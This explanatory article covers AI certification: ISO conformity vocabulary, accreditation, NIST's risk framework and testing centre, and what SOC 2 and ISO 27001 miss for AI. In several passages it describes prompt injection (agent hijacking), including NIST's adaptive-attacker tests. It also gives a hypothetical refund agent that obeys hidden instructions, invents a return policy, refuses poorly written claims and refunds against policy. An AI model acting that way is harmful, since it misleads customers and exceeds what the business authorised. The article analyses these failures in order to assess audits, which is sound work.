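# Certification of AI Systems: What the Schemes Test and Whether They Can Be Relied On

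## What does it mean to certify something?

Certifying an AI system means having an independent body confirm in writing that the system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, meets a published set of requirements. Certification serves people who have to rely on the system but cannot examine it themselves, such as a hospital choosing diagnostic software or an insurer deciding whether to cover a company that uses AI. It is one part of AI assurance, the wider trade of measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK trade at over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assurance firms made up only a small portion of that trade.

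Certifiers of AI borrow their procedures and most of their terms from industries that have tested and inspected things for decades. These terms have fixed meanings that people tend to blur in everyday speech.

### The vocabulary

A standard is a published document that sets requirements or gives guidance. In documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, according to ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO's standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2015). An auditor cannot certify against a document made up only of recommendations, because nobody can fail it. ISO standards are also negotiated, and publication requires approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012).

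Conformity assessment is the general term for checking something against requirements. ISO (2020), in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that it can also demonstrate that they are not. An assessor first selects what to examine, often by taking a sample, and then establishes the facts. A test does this by measuring some characteristic of the thing according to a set procedure. An audit does it by gathering information and judging how far the thing meets requirements that were fixed beforehand. Someone then reviews whether the evidence is good enough, decides whether the requirements are met, and issues a statement if they are. An audit doesn't have to lead to a statement, since a company can commission one for its own use and keep the findings private.

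ISO uses "attestation" to mean issuing the statement, whoever does it. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for their formal opinion on a company's claims about its own controls, as in the SOC 2 reports that software companies show their customers. Software buyers will usually encounter the narrower sense.

The remaining terms depend on who makes the statement. In ISO's scheme, a first party is the provider of the thing being assessed, or the organisation under assessment. A second party is a customer, a user or someone representing users. For example, a bank that sends its own specialists to examine a software supplier is carrying out a second-party review. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the thing as a user. If a company hires an outside consultant to do its internal audit, the audit is still first-party, because control matters more than employment.

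In ISO's terms, a first party's statement is a declaration and a third party's is a certification. A third party's statement about the competence and impartiality of a certifier or a laboratory is instead called an accreditation. ISO has no special word for a customer's statement. Ordinary usage is looser. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment of facial emotion recognition software against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and calls this self-certification, which is a contradiction under ISO's definitions.

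People pay for a certificate because the certifier is independent. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explanatory article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), says this independence makes third-party certification the most credible kind. Training slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, add that the third party has a financial interest in the assessment, though it has none in the deal between seller and buyer.

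### The chain of trust

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the requirements, but neither issues certificates. A company that wants one has to hire a certifier, also known as a certification body, which audits the company and signs the certificate. A company that claims to be "certified by ISO" is therefore mistaken, and ISO lets nobody use its logo in connection with a certificate.

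An accreditation body, in turn, checks the certifier. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) assesses certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its assessors check whether the certifier's auditors, and the people who review their reports, understand the industry and technology involved, and whether the certifier makes decisions impartially. According to ANSI, before the first version of that standard appeared in 2006, certifiers of quality management and of environmental management followed separate documents, and what counted as a competent auditor varied by sector and region.

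Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation, in which teams from other accreditation bodies assess them using a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2026). Those that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, which is meant to get a certificate from one country accepted in another. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run that arrangement in place of two older organisations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Use of the older organisations' marks is expected to end on 1 January 2029 or later, according to a letter to regulators circulated by the Australian accreditation body NATA (*Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated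 Accreditation*, 2026). Until then, a valid certificate may carry the Global ACI, IAF or ILAC mark.

Accreditation bodies gain recognition activity by activity. Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* (2026) for the Czech Accreditation Institute gives each activity its own date: testing and calibration from November 2000, inspection from October 2012, and proficiency testing from May 2019. In Japan, IAJapan's *Global ACI MRA* lists its recognition for calibration, testing, the production of reference materials and product certification, but not management systems. Because the word "accredited" alone doesn't specify what the accreditation covers, NATA's letter recommends that contracts and regulations ask for accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope".

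Certifiers may also operate without accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, and ISO cautions that those who do are not necessarily disreputable. Their certificates are harder to check, however, because the public database CertSearch lists only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. A buyer who finds no entry there cannot tell whether a certificate is false or just unaccredited without asking the certifier.

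Different kinds of body work to different standards, and the numbers recur wherever people discuss AI certificates.

| Body | What it does | Standard for the body |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier of management systems | Audits how an organisation runs an activity | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Certifier of products, processes and services | Checks the thing itself against requirements for it | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Certifier of persons | Checks what an individual knows and can do | ISO/IEC 17024 |
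| Testing laboratory | Measures and reports results | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the certifiers and laboratories above | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Two of these standards have been under revision. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced a new edition of the standard for certifiers of persons in April 2026. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took comments on the final draft of a new ISO/IEC 17065 until 28 October.

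A product certifier may use a laboratory's test report as evidence when deciding whether to certify a product, but the report is not itself a certificate. Accrediting the laboratory does not guarantee its results. In the United States, NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* describes its accreditation as solely a finding of competence, and forbids laboratories to cite it in a way that implies product certification.

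### Four things a certifier can certify

Suppose a company called Tarnbrook sells software that ranks job applications, and its website displays an "AI certified" badge. The badge could mean at least four things.

It could refer to Tarnbrook's management system, which is the policies, roles, records and reviews the company uses to control its AI work. In that case, an auditor has looked at, for example, who may approve a new release, how staff record complaints, and whether managers act on them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, such a certificate demonstrates that the management system conforms to the standard, can consistently achieve Tarnbrook's own stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. ISO's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) states that the certificate belongs to the management system, not to the organisation as a whole or its products.

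The distinction between certifying a company's management system and certifying its products predates AI. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a statement by IAF and ISO that has since been replaced by a general version, covers the best-known quality management standard. It says that a certificate should give confidence in a company's ability to deliver what customers and the law require, but does not ensure that every item will conform or make the product a certified product. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which is about AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, applies the same distinction to ISO/IEC 42001. It says that the auditor determines whether the organisation meets the requirements for its management system, and that evaluating the AI system is a separate job.

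The badge could instead refer to the product. Software counts as a product under ISO/IEC 17065, and in this case the requirements apply to the ranking software itself. For instance, it might have to give the same score to two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. How thoroughly the product is checked depends on the certification scheme, the set of rules that a particular certificate follows. Some schemes only test one specimen, which the trade calls type testing. Others repeat the tests at intervals. The most thorough also assess the maker's quality management and take samples from production and from the open market.

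A certifier may instead have examined a single process, such as how Tarnbrook removes names and photographs from old applications before training its software on them. The finding would then cover only that process, not how the software ranks applications.

Finally, two of Tarnbrook's engineers may hold certificates for passing an examination in AI risk management. These certificates cover what the engineers know, and the engineers keep them when they change jobs.

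All four would be honest uses of the word. But a job applicant who wants to know how the software will treat her application would learn this directly only from the product certificate, and only for the properties its requirements cover. A worse possibility is that Tarnbrook designed the badge itself, with no third party involved.

### Scope, expiry and yearly audits

The scope statement on the certificate should show which of these is true, since the badge alone cannot. For products, processes and services, ISO/IEC 17065 requires the scope to identify what was certified, the scheme, and the standard and its publication date. For a management system, the scope lists the activities covered and usually the sites. If Tarnbrook's certificate covers "development and support of recruitment software, Leeds office", then the customer-service chatbot that its Toronto team builds falls outside it,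 even though both products appear under the same logo.

Certificates also expire. A management system certificate usually lasts three years, with a full audit at the start, shorter surveillance audits in between, and a recertification audit before the end. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), a ruling from the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, requires at least one audit in every calendar year. The ruling concerned a recertification audit that was due on 1 December but slipped to 15 January. The certifier must treat such a delay as exceptional and document the reason, and it must still carry out the audit already due in the new year.

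Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates so that clients had to pay for the next audit before receiving the next certificate. In March 2026 European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) ruled that a certificate must show when the three-year cycle ends, whatever else is printed on it. A certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate between audits, for example because the client no longer meets the requirements. A copy may therefore stay on the client's website after the certificate has stopped being valid.

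Clients with certified products have a further duty between audits, which is to tell the certifier about changes to the product. ISO/IEC 17065 gives this as an example of what a client must do to keep its certificate. It is fairly clear what counts as a change to a kettle, but for an AI system that depends on what is considered part of the product.

### Model, system and agent

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input such as a text into an output such as a score or another text. An AI system is the model plus whatever a company adds to make it useful, such as written instructions, data sources, filters and a user interface. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending messages, running code or changing records.

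Tarnbrook probably rents its model from a large developer instead of training its own. It adds each client's hiring criteria and a page where recruiters see the ranking, and the product it sells is a system. If it also lets the software write to candidates, book interviews and close the files of those it rejects, it is selling an agent, and a mistake that a recruiter might have caught on the screen goes straight to the candidate.

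A certificate for the developer's model would cover nothing that Tarnbrook added. A certificate for Tarnbrook's system would rest on tests done with a particular model inside, so if the developer replaces that model, the certifier has to decide whether the system is still the product it examined. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for AI agents, considers companies that build large numbers of agents on one shared model, and its registry would record each agent as a separate legal object. It also treats examining whether a particular system keeps to its mandate and certifying the company's management system as separate engagements.

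### What a certifier can assert

A certificate is a certifier's assertion that it examined a named object and found enough evidence that the object met named requirements, within a stated scope and period. Under ISO's vocabulary standard, this assertion conveys assurance but does not in itself create a contractual or legal guarantee. The same standard allows requirements to be detailed or general, so certificates differ in how much they assert. Suppose one standard requires Tarnbrook's software to score matched pairs of applications within two points of each other in 99 out of 100 trials. The certifier can then assert that the software did so under test. If another standard requires Tarnbrook to have a procedure for investigating unequal scores, the certifier can assert that the procedure exists and that the staff follow it.

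## Does NIST certify AI systems?

NIST does not certify AI systems. It is a federal agency in the US Department of Commerce that develops ways of measuring things. In AI, it publishes guidance, drafts standards for other bodies to finish, and runs tests.

NIST's AI programme page, last updated on 30 September 2026, doesn't list certification among its five areas of work: testing methods, resources for people who make decisions about AI, international standards, applications in fields such as manufacturing, and the use of AI in research. (The page now uses "super intelligence" for AI, under a presidential order of 29 September.) NIST has continued with the same kind of work since then, releasing a draft classification of attacks on AI systems on 9 November and inviting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Even I.S. Partners' *NIST AI RMF*, a commercial guide to NIST's best-known AI document,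 says that the document comes with no formal certification.

Many people believe otherwise, and that document is where most of the confusion starts.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. It is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. NIST's press release describes it as "a guidance document for voluntary use".

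The central part of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories and sorts under four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including who answers for AI risks, what training staff receive and whether anyone keeps an inventory of the AI systems in use. Map covers what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, the organisation tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped. Manage covers what it does about the results, including whether to use the system at all. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, but leaves the order to them (*AI RMF Core*, 2023).

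Under one subcategory, Measure 2.6, the organisation should regularly evaluate the safety risks found under Map. It should also demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk stays within "the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge.

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts arriving emergency patients by urgency. Under Map 5.1, the staff write down how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The worst is that the software sends someone with a heart attack to the back of the queue. Under Map 1.5, they set the risk tolerance, the most risk the hospital will accept, at one missed emergency in 1,000. Under Measure 2.6, they test whether the software stays within that tolerance. They run it on records of 20,000 past emergencies and it misses 14, or 0.7 in 1,000, so it passes. They also try cases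 unlike anything in its training data, such as newborns, and check that it refers these to a nurse instead of ranking them itself. Under Manage 1.1, the hospital decides whether to go ahead, and under Manage 2.4, it decides who can switch the software off.

A hospital that did all this would know far more about its software than one that had only watched the sales demonstration. But the framework does not set how many missed emergencies a hospital should accept. NIST says it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A stricter hospital might tolerate only one missed emergency in 5,000 and reject the same software for the same 14 misses. A laxer one might tolerate one in 100 and accept software several times worse. All three hospitals would have followed the framework. NIST refers organisations to any limits set by their laws, regulators and professions, and where none exist it tells them to define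 a reasonable tolerance themselves.

### Why nobody can pass or fail it

A threshold that the company chooses for itself doesn't rule out certification, since management system certificates also refer to a company's own policy and objectives. But the framework sets no minimum that every user must meet. Organisations may select among the categories, and NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The companion Playbook, which suggests actions for each outcome, invites users to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. A company that adopts four of the 72 outcomes is using the framework as NIST intends, so an auditor would have no grounds for calling the missing outcomes a failure.

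An auditor who insisted on all 72 would still have to determine whether a company had achieved them. Measure 2.11 calls on the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A company that finds its software badly biased and documents this has satisfied the measure. It is then supposed to do something about the bias under Manage, but how much depends on its own risk tolerance. To check that a system has been "demonstrated to be safe", the auditor would need an agreed method of demonstration, and NIST lists the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the main difficulties of managing AI risk. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation may even record that it will not or cannot measure certain risks. This is reasonable advice for a risk manager, who has to work with the methods that exist, but a certifier needs requirements definite enough for two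 auditors to reach the same decision from the same evidence.

NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, and will update the Playbook afterwards. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, is therefore unlikely to stay as it is. A vendor that claims to follow the framework should say which version it means.

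NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt a framework to a particular use or technology. The profile for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) dates from July 2024 and is abridged in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it contains more than 200 voluntary actions across 12 categories of risk. Organisations can also write their own profiles, one for how they manage AI now and another for how they would like to, so here too they set the target they work towards.

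The draft Cyber AI Profile is based on a different framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that the profile covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The preliminary draft is nonbinding and was open for comment until 30 January 2026.

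### What NIST does test

NIST also runs tests, and a test by a government agency can easily sound like a certificate.

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers, so NIST keeps the data in a closed environment. A data provider, such as a genomics laboratory, submits a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how the model compares with others on the same data and metrics. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

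NIST plans to make the results public, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). A buyer could learn from them that one model reads a certain kind of image more accurately than another. Such a ranking is useful, but the top-ranked model may still not be good enough for the job. The evaluation also covers only models, not whatever a vendor has built around them.

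A second project is a method for organisations that want to do their own testing. NIST released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on 7 August, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the method's four stages.

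1. *Articulate and organise.* Tarnbrook states what it wants to find out and plans the evaluation around it. It might want to know whether recruiters overlook good candidates because the software ranked them low.
2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and how. In NIST's terms, it assembles "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. An event might be a trial in which recruiters shortlist from the same 200 applications with and without the ranking.
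3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the trial and collects the data.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* It works out what the data can support. If the trial used only applications for office jobs, Tarnbrook has learned little about how the software handles warehouse jobs.

The method is meant to produce different evaluations for different companies. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations are to build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests. Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, approves, and warns companies against announcing that a system has "passed TEVV". The draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. Marks still expects pressure to standardise the process, because organisations want consistency, auditors want evidence and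 executives want results they can understand. That pressure seems legitimate, because evaluations that each company designs for itself may be more informative about each product but give a customer with five competing vendors very little to compare.

NIST does help write standards that might one day be used for certification. Under its "zero drafts" project, it writes the first version of a standard and passes it to standards bodies. In its outline for a draft on AI testing, NIST says a US committee may propose the draft to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. If SC 42 takes it up, NIST expects to have no more influence over the outcome than a typical contributor. It also plans to keep the draft general, without prescribing particular test methods.

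### The government's model-testing centre

NIST also houses the US government's centre for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The March slides from NIST describe a serious testing operation. The centre measured models' general abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and worked with other agencies to assess abilities that someone could misuse in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. It also studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in, say, an email, and an AI agent reads and follows them. To test this, the staff built a replica of Google's office software and had language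 models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They then built an automated attacker that repeatedly varies and retries its most successful attacks, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. They found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

A certifier of AI systems would want this sort of evidence. However, the centre did the work under agreements that provide for sharing results confidentially with developers so that they can improve their safeguards. The agreements also give the centre privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service that would forbid its staff to attack them. Developers might well be less forthcoming if a bad result meant losing a certificate. But a hospital or a bank cannot consult the results unless the centre chooses to publish them.

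ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

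Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' earlier story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither story contains evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders cannot check this while the reports stay private. A certifier in the same position would have trouble showing that its decisions were impartial. The AP contrasts the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data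 and sets national standards.

### What a NIST-backed scheme would need

NIST has a formal role in certification in other fields through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which accredits testing laboratories but does not certify products. Each field has its own handbook. NIST's *NVLAP Handbooks and Lab Bulletins*, updated in March 2026, lists 20 handbooks, none of them for AI. Their subjects include asbestos, carpets, electric motors, cryptography, voting systems and biometrics.

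For health IT, a separate federal office runs a certification programme and sets its rules, and NVLAP has written those rules into its programme for the laboratories that do the testing. To set up a similar programme for AI, someone would first have to write requirements that a system can fail, and test methods that give the same result in different laboratories. NVLAP would then need a handbook that sets out what an AI testing laboratory must be able to do, and enough qualified laboratories would have to apply. Finally, some body would have to issue the certificates and withdraw them when necessary.

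Such schemes also need ongoing maintenance. In cryptography, NVLAP requires each laboratory to submit a minimum number of product test reports, which it treats as one sign that the laboratory is still proficient. In 2026 it paused all new applications in that field. Staying proficient would presumably be harder for AI testing laboratories, since AI products change faster.

### What "NIST AI RMF certified" can mean

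A vendor or training firm that uses this phrase is describing something other than a certificate from NIST, and there are several candidates.

The vendor may have compared its own practices with the framework and judged them satisfactory. Under ISO's definitions this is a declaration, supported only by the vendor's word. Alternatively, an employee may have taken a course and passed the exam. A training firm that advertises "NIST AI RMF certification" can offer at most a personal certificate of this kind, which would not show that the graduate's employer had put any of the 72 outcomes into practice.

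A private body may also have examined the vendor under a scheme that borrows from the framework. The RAI Institute's certification programme, for example, "aligns with and incorporates the concepts and approach" of the framework, and also draws on legal requirements and emerging norms. Anyone can legitimately rewrite NIST's outcomes as requirements with thresholds and certify companies against them. But the private body then decides what counts as a pass, so the certificate's reliability depends on those decisions.

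A vendor that claims NIST certification may instead hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how it manages AI. NIST publishes a table that matches the framework's categories to the clauses of that standard, and companies seeking the certificate often use the framework to assess risk, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. A salesperson can then shorten "certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which maps to the NIST framework" to "NIST certified". A buyer can check such claims by asking who issued the certificate and against which document.

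The belief probably also persists because NIST's guidance has more influence than ordinary advice. Crowell & Moring think the Cyber AI Profile, though voluntary, could become a de facto benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge a company's diligence in cybersecurity. They also point out that Congress has told the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys, and that the Pentagon has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards compulsory for its suppliers. If it did the same with NIST's AI guidance, the requirements would come from the Pentagon rather than NIST.

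State law adds to the impression that NIST certifies AI systems. Some state AI laws refer to recognised risk management frameworks when judging whether a company was diligent, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial site. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as passed in 2025, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The defence depends on what the company did, and the Act does not require a certificate. To use the defence, a company would need records of its reviews, its tests and what it changed afterwards.

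## What do SOC 2 and ISO 27001 leave out when the product is an AI system?

A software company that sells to other businesses often has to show them a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or both. Each concerns how the company protects information. A company can have both and still sell an AI system that harms customers without compromising any information, for instance by giving wrong advice.

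### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the measures it takes to keep its commitments to customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets out the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The company chooses which of the five categories in that title the accountant will examine.

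The choice of categories matters for AI products. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2025) covers security, availability and confidentiality, but not processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. The company's contract software includes Leah, an AI "contract analyst" that picks out key dates and obligations and automatically enters them in the customer's records. If Leah misread a renewal date and a customer missed the deadline, the accountant's opinion would still be correct, because it does not cover the accuracy of processing.

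A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of an organization's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gives an opinion on METR's security controls as of 1 August 2025. ContractPod's Type 2 report covers the year to 30 September 2024. A company that designed good controls in July and ignored them from September could get a good Type 1 report for August, but should not get a good Type 2 report for the year.

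Two of METR's controls are typical. Every quarter, METR reviews who has access to its systems, so that staff keep only the access they need. As evidence, an auditor could accept a dated list of accounts, the reviewer's sign-off and records that someone removed any unnecessary access. METR also commits to regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system. The evidence would be the testers' report and proof that engineers had fixed the serious flaws. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would want such records from throughout the period it covers.

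The SOC 2 opinions on METR and ContractPod both exclude the cloud company that hosts the system (Amazon and Microsoft, respectively). Both also include a warning that people can make mistakes or get around controls. Because a SOC 2 report is an opinion, "SOC 2 certified" is a loose expression, and a company can have a report that lists problems. The audit firm KPMG says the report highlights any deviations from how the controls were supposed to work, so a buyer should read the test results as well as the opinion.

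### ISO/IEC 27001

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system for information security. ISO describes the aim as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the information. Integrity means that it stays correct and complete, so an employee who accidentally deletes a row from a file compromises it. Availability means that people can access the information when they need it, which they can't do if the database goes down without an adequate backup.

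Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 27001 require a company to assess its security risks, treat them and keep improving. A company that claims conformity must meet all of these requirements (IEC, 2022). An annex lists 93 controls, and the company has to justify any it omits.

Two of the controls in ISO (2022) cover backups and logs. The company must keep backup copies and test them regularly. An auditor could accept the record of a recent test in which staff restored a system from its backup, and might ask to see the restored files. The company must also log relevant events, protect the logs and analyse them. The auditor could look at the logs, check who can alter them, and ask for an example of an alert that someone followed up.

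Both schemes depend heavily on which risks the company has identified. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, recommends building AI-specific risks into the existing SOC 2 framework. If a company does this, its auditor will examine the controls it has chosen for those risks. But the SOC 2 criteria don't list any AI risks, so if the company overlooks one, its auditor may too.

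### Six ways a refund agent can fail

Suppose Tarnbrook's Toronto team turns its customer-service chatbot into an agent and sells it to a furniture shop. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, answers questions about the shop's policies and can refund up to £200 without human approval. The team trained it partly on old customer chats.

Every assumption in the table favors Tarnbrook. Its SOC 2 report is Type 2 and covers all five categories, and the agent is within the scope of both the report and the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The auditors also did their work properly, which can't be taken for granted, since a notice on AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page mentions anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor.

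| Failure | Would SOC 2 have examined it? | Would ISO/IEC 27001 have examined it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the customer database | Yes, through controls on access, encryption and monitoring | Yes, through similar controls and the company's risk assessment |
| The agent gives one customer another's address, learned from an old chat | Partly: how Tarnbrook protects stored chats, but not what the model can reveal | Partly: the same, and whether Tarnbrook masks personal details |
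| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message | Only if Tarnbrook treats this as a risk or includes it in penetration tests | Only on the same conditions |
| The agent invents a policy that sofas can be returned for a year | Partly: Tarnbrook's controls on accuracy, but not the answers themselves | No, beyond checking that nobody has tampered with the real policy |
| The agent refuses more claims from people who write clumsy English | No | No |
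| The agent refunds £180 against the shop's policy | Partly: the £200 limit and the log, but not the decision | Partly: the same |

If Tarnbrook removed names and addresses from the old chats before training, the address leak becomes much less likely, and an auditor can confirm the removal from the company's records. But somebody would have to prompt the model to find out whether an address slipped through, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires this.

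The hidden instructions are an example of agent hijacking, also known as prompt injection, which NIST's testing centre studied. Unlike in an ordinary break-in, the attacker needs no password, because the agent's job is to read customers' messages. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser says that both prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions fall outside the scope of existing certifications.

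This claim is slightly too strong for unauthorised actions. A payment system that blocks any refund above £200 is an ordinary security control, and an auditor can check that it works. But an auditor would find nothing wrong in the records of the £180 refund, where the only fault was the agent's decision. An account with permission to issue refunds issued one below the limit, and the log recorded it.

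The invented policy raises the same problem. State of AI, a summary site, quotes April 2026 guidance from the audit firm Linford & Co that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI", only on the controls around it. If Tarnbrook checks 100 of the agent's answers every week, the auditor can confirm that it does so and corrects the errors. The site adds that an auditor may examine whether a company tested for bias, but not whether the results were fair. For the clumsy English, the auditor would have a test to examine only if Tarnbrook had chosen to run one.

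### Why a security control is easier to check

Most security controls have a defined correct state. When an employee leaves, the company should close her account, and an auditor can check this by comparing the list of leavers with the list of open accounts. Automated controls are even easier to test. To check a £200 refund limit, the auditor tries once to refund £201. If the payment system blocks the refund, it will keep blocking refunds of that size unless someone changes the rule.

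One trial of the agent shows much less, because it may answer the same question differently the next time. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, notes that this randomness challenges long-standing ways of testing software. Suppose the agent invents a policy in one conversation out of 500, and an auditor reads 25 conversations chosen at random. The auditor has about a 5% chance of finding an invented policy (1 − (499/500)²⁵), and would have to read about 1,500 conversations to raise that chance to 95%. At the same error rate, a shop with 20,000 conversations a month would mislead about 40 customers in that time.

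Auditors could deal with this by running more tests, which computers make easy. Agreeing on what counts as a correct answer is harder. Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline because the sofa arrived late. The shop's manager might want the agent to give the refund, while its finance director wants it to refuse. Two auditors could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the agent had failed.

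The distinction between security and AI behaviour is not sharp. Security auditors also have to make judgements, for example about whether a company has taken a risk seriously enough, and some rules for an AI agent are definite, such as never revealing another customer's address. A certifier could test a rule like that, but SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 don't require it.

### Why security certification still matters

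SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates still matter to a buyer of AI. HITRUST argues that AI systems are IT systems, and that nobody can give meaningful assurance about their security without considering the underlying technology.

If any employee can edit the refund agent's written instructions, last month's test results may not apply to the agent now in use. If Tarnbrook keeps no logs, the shop cannot find out how many customers were told about the one-year return policy. And a thief with the right password can steal the customer data even if the agent is polite and accurate. Good security lets people test an agent, know that the tested version is the one in use, and trace what went wrong.

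A security report is useful for an organization like METR, which holds confidential information about unreleased AI models, including the fact that some of them exist. A developer deciding whether to share such information needs to know how METR will protect it. METR's SOC 2 opinion doesn't address whether its evaluations are any good.

HITRUST (2026) also advertises that 99.62% of the environments it has certified are breach-free. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show how much the certification contributed, since companies that seek it may already have been more careful. The figure counts only breaches, so it leaves out other failures, such as an AI agent inventing a policy.

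### Adding AI to a security audit

Accountants can add controls from another framework to a SOC 2 report, which is then called a SOC 2+ report. The audit firm Schellman suggests adding the 38 controls from ISO/IEC 42001, which cover areas such as impact assessments and data handling. KPMG's *Reimagining controls assurance with AI* (2026) announces an opinion of this kind on a company's AI governance and controls. From such a report, Tarnbrook's customer would learn more about how Tarnbrook runs its AI work, but not how often the agent gets refunds wrong.

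HITRUST's AI security certification, launched in November 2024, goes further into the technology. It considers 13 threats, including prompt injection, sensitive information in the output, "confabulation" (confident but false statements) and "excessive agency" (an AI system acting beyond what its developers or the rules intended). The certification and its underlying security assessment together cover five of the six failures in the table, all except the biased refusals. HITRUST states that the certification is about security, and that fairness, privacy and safety are separate risks.

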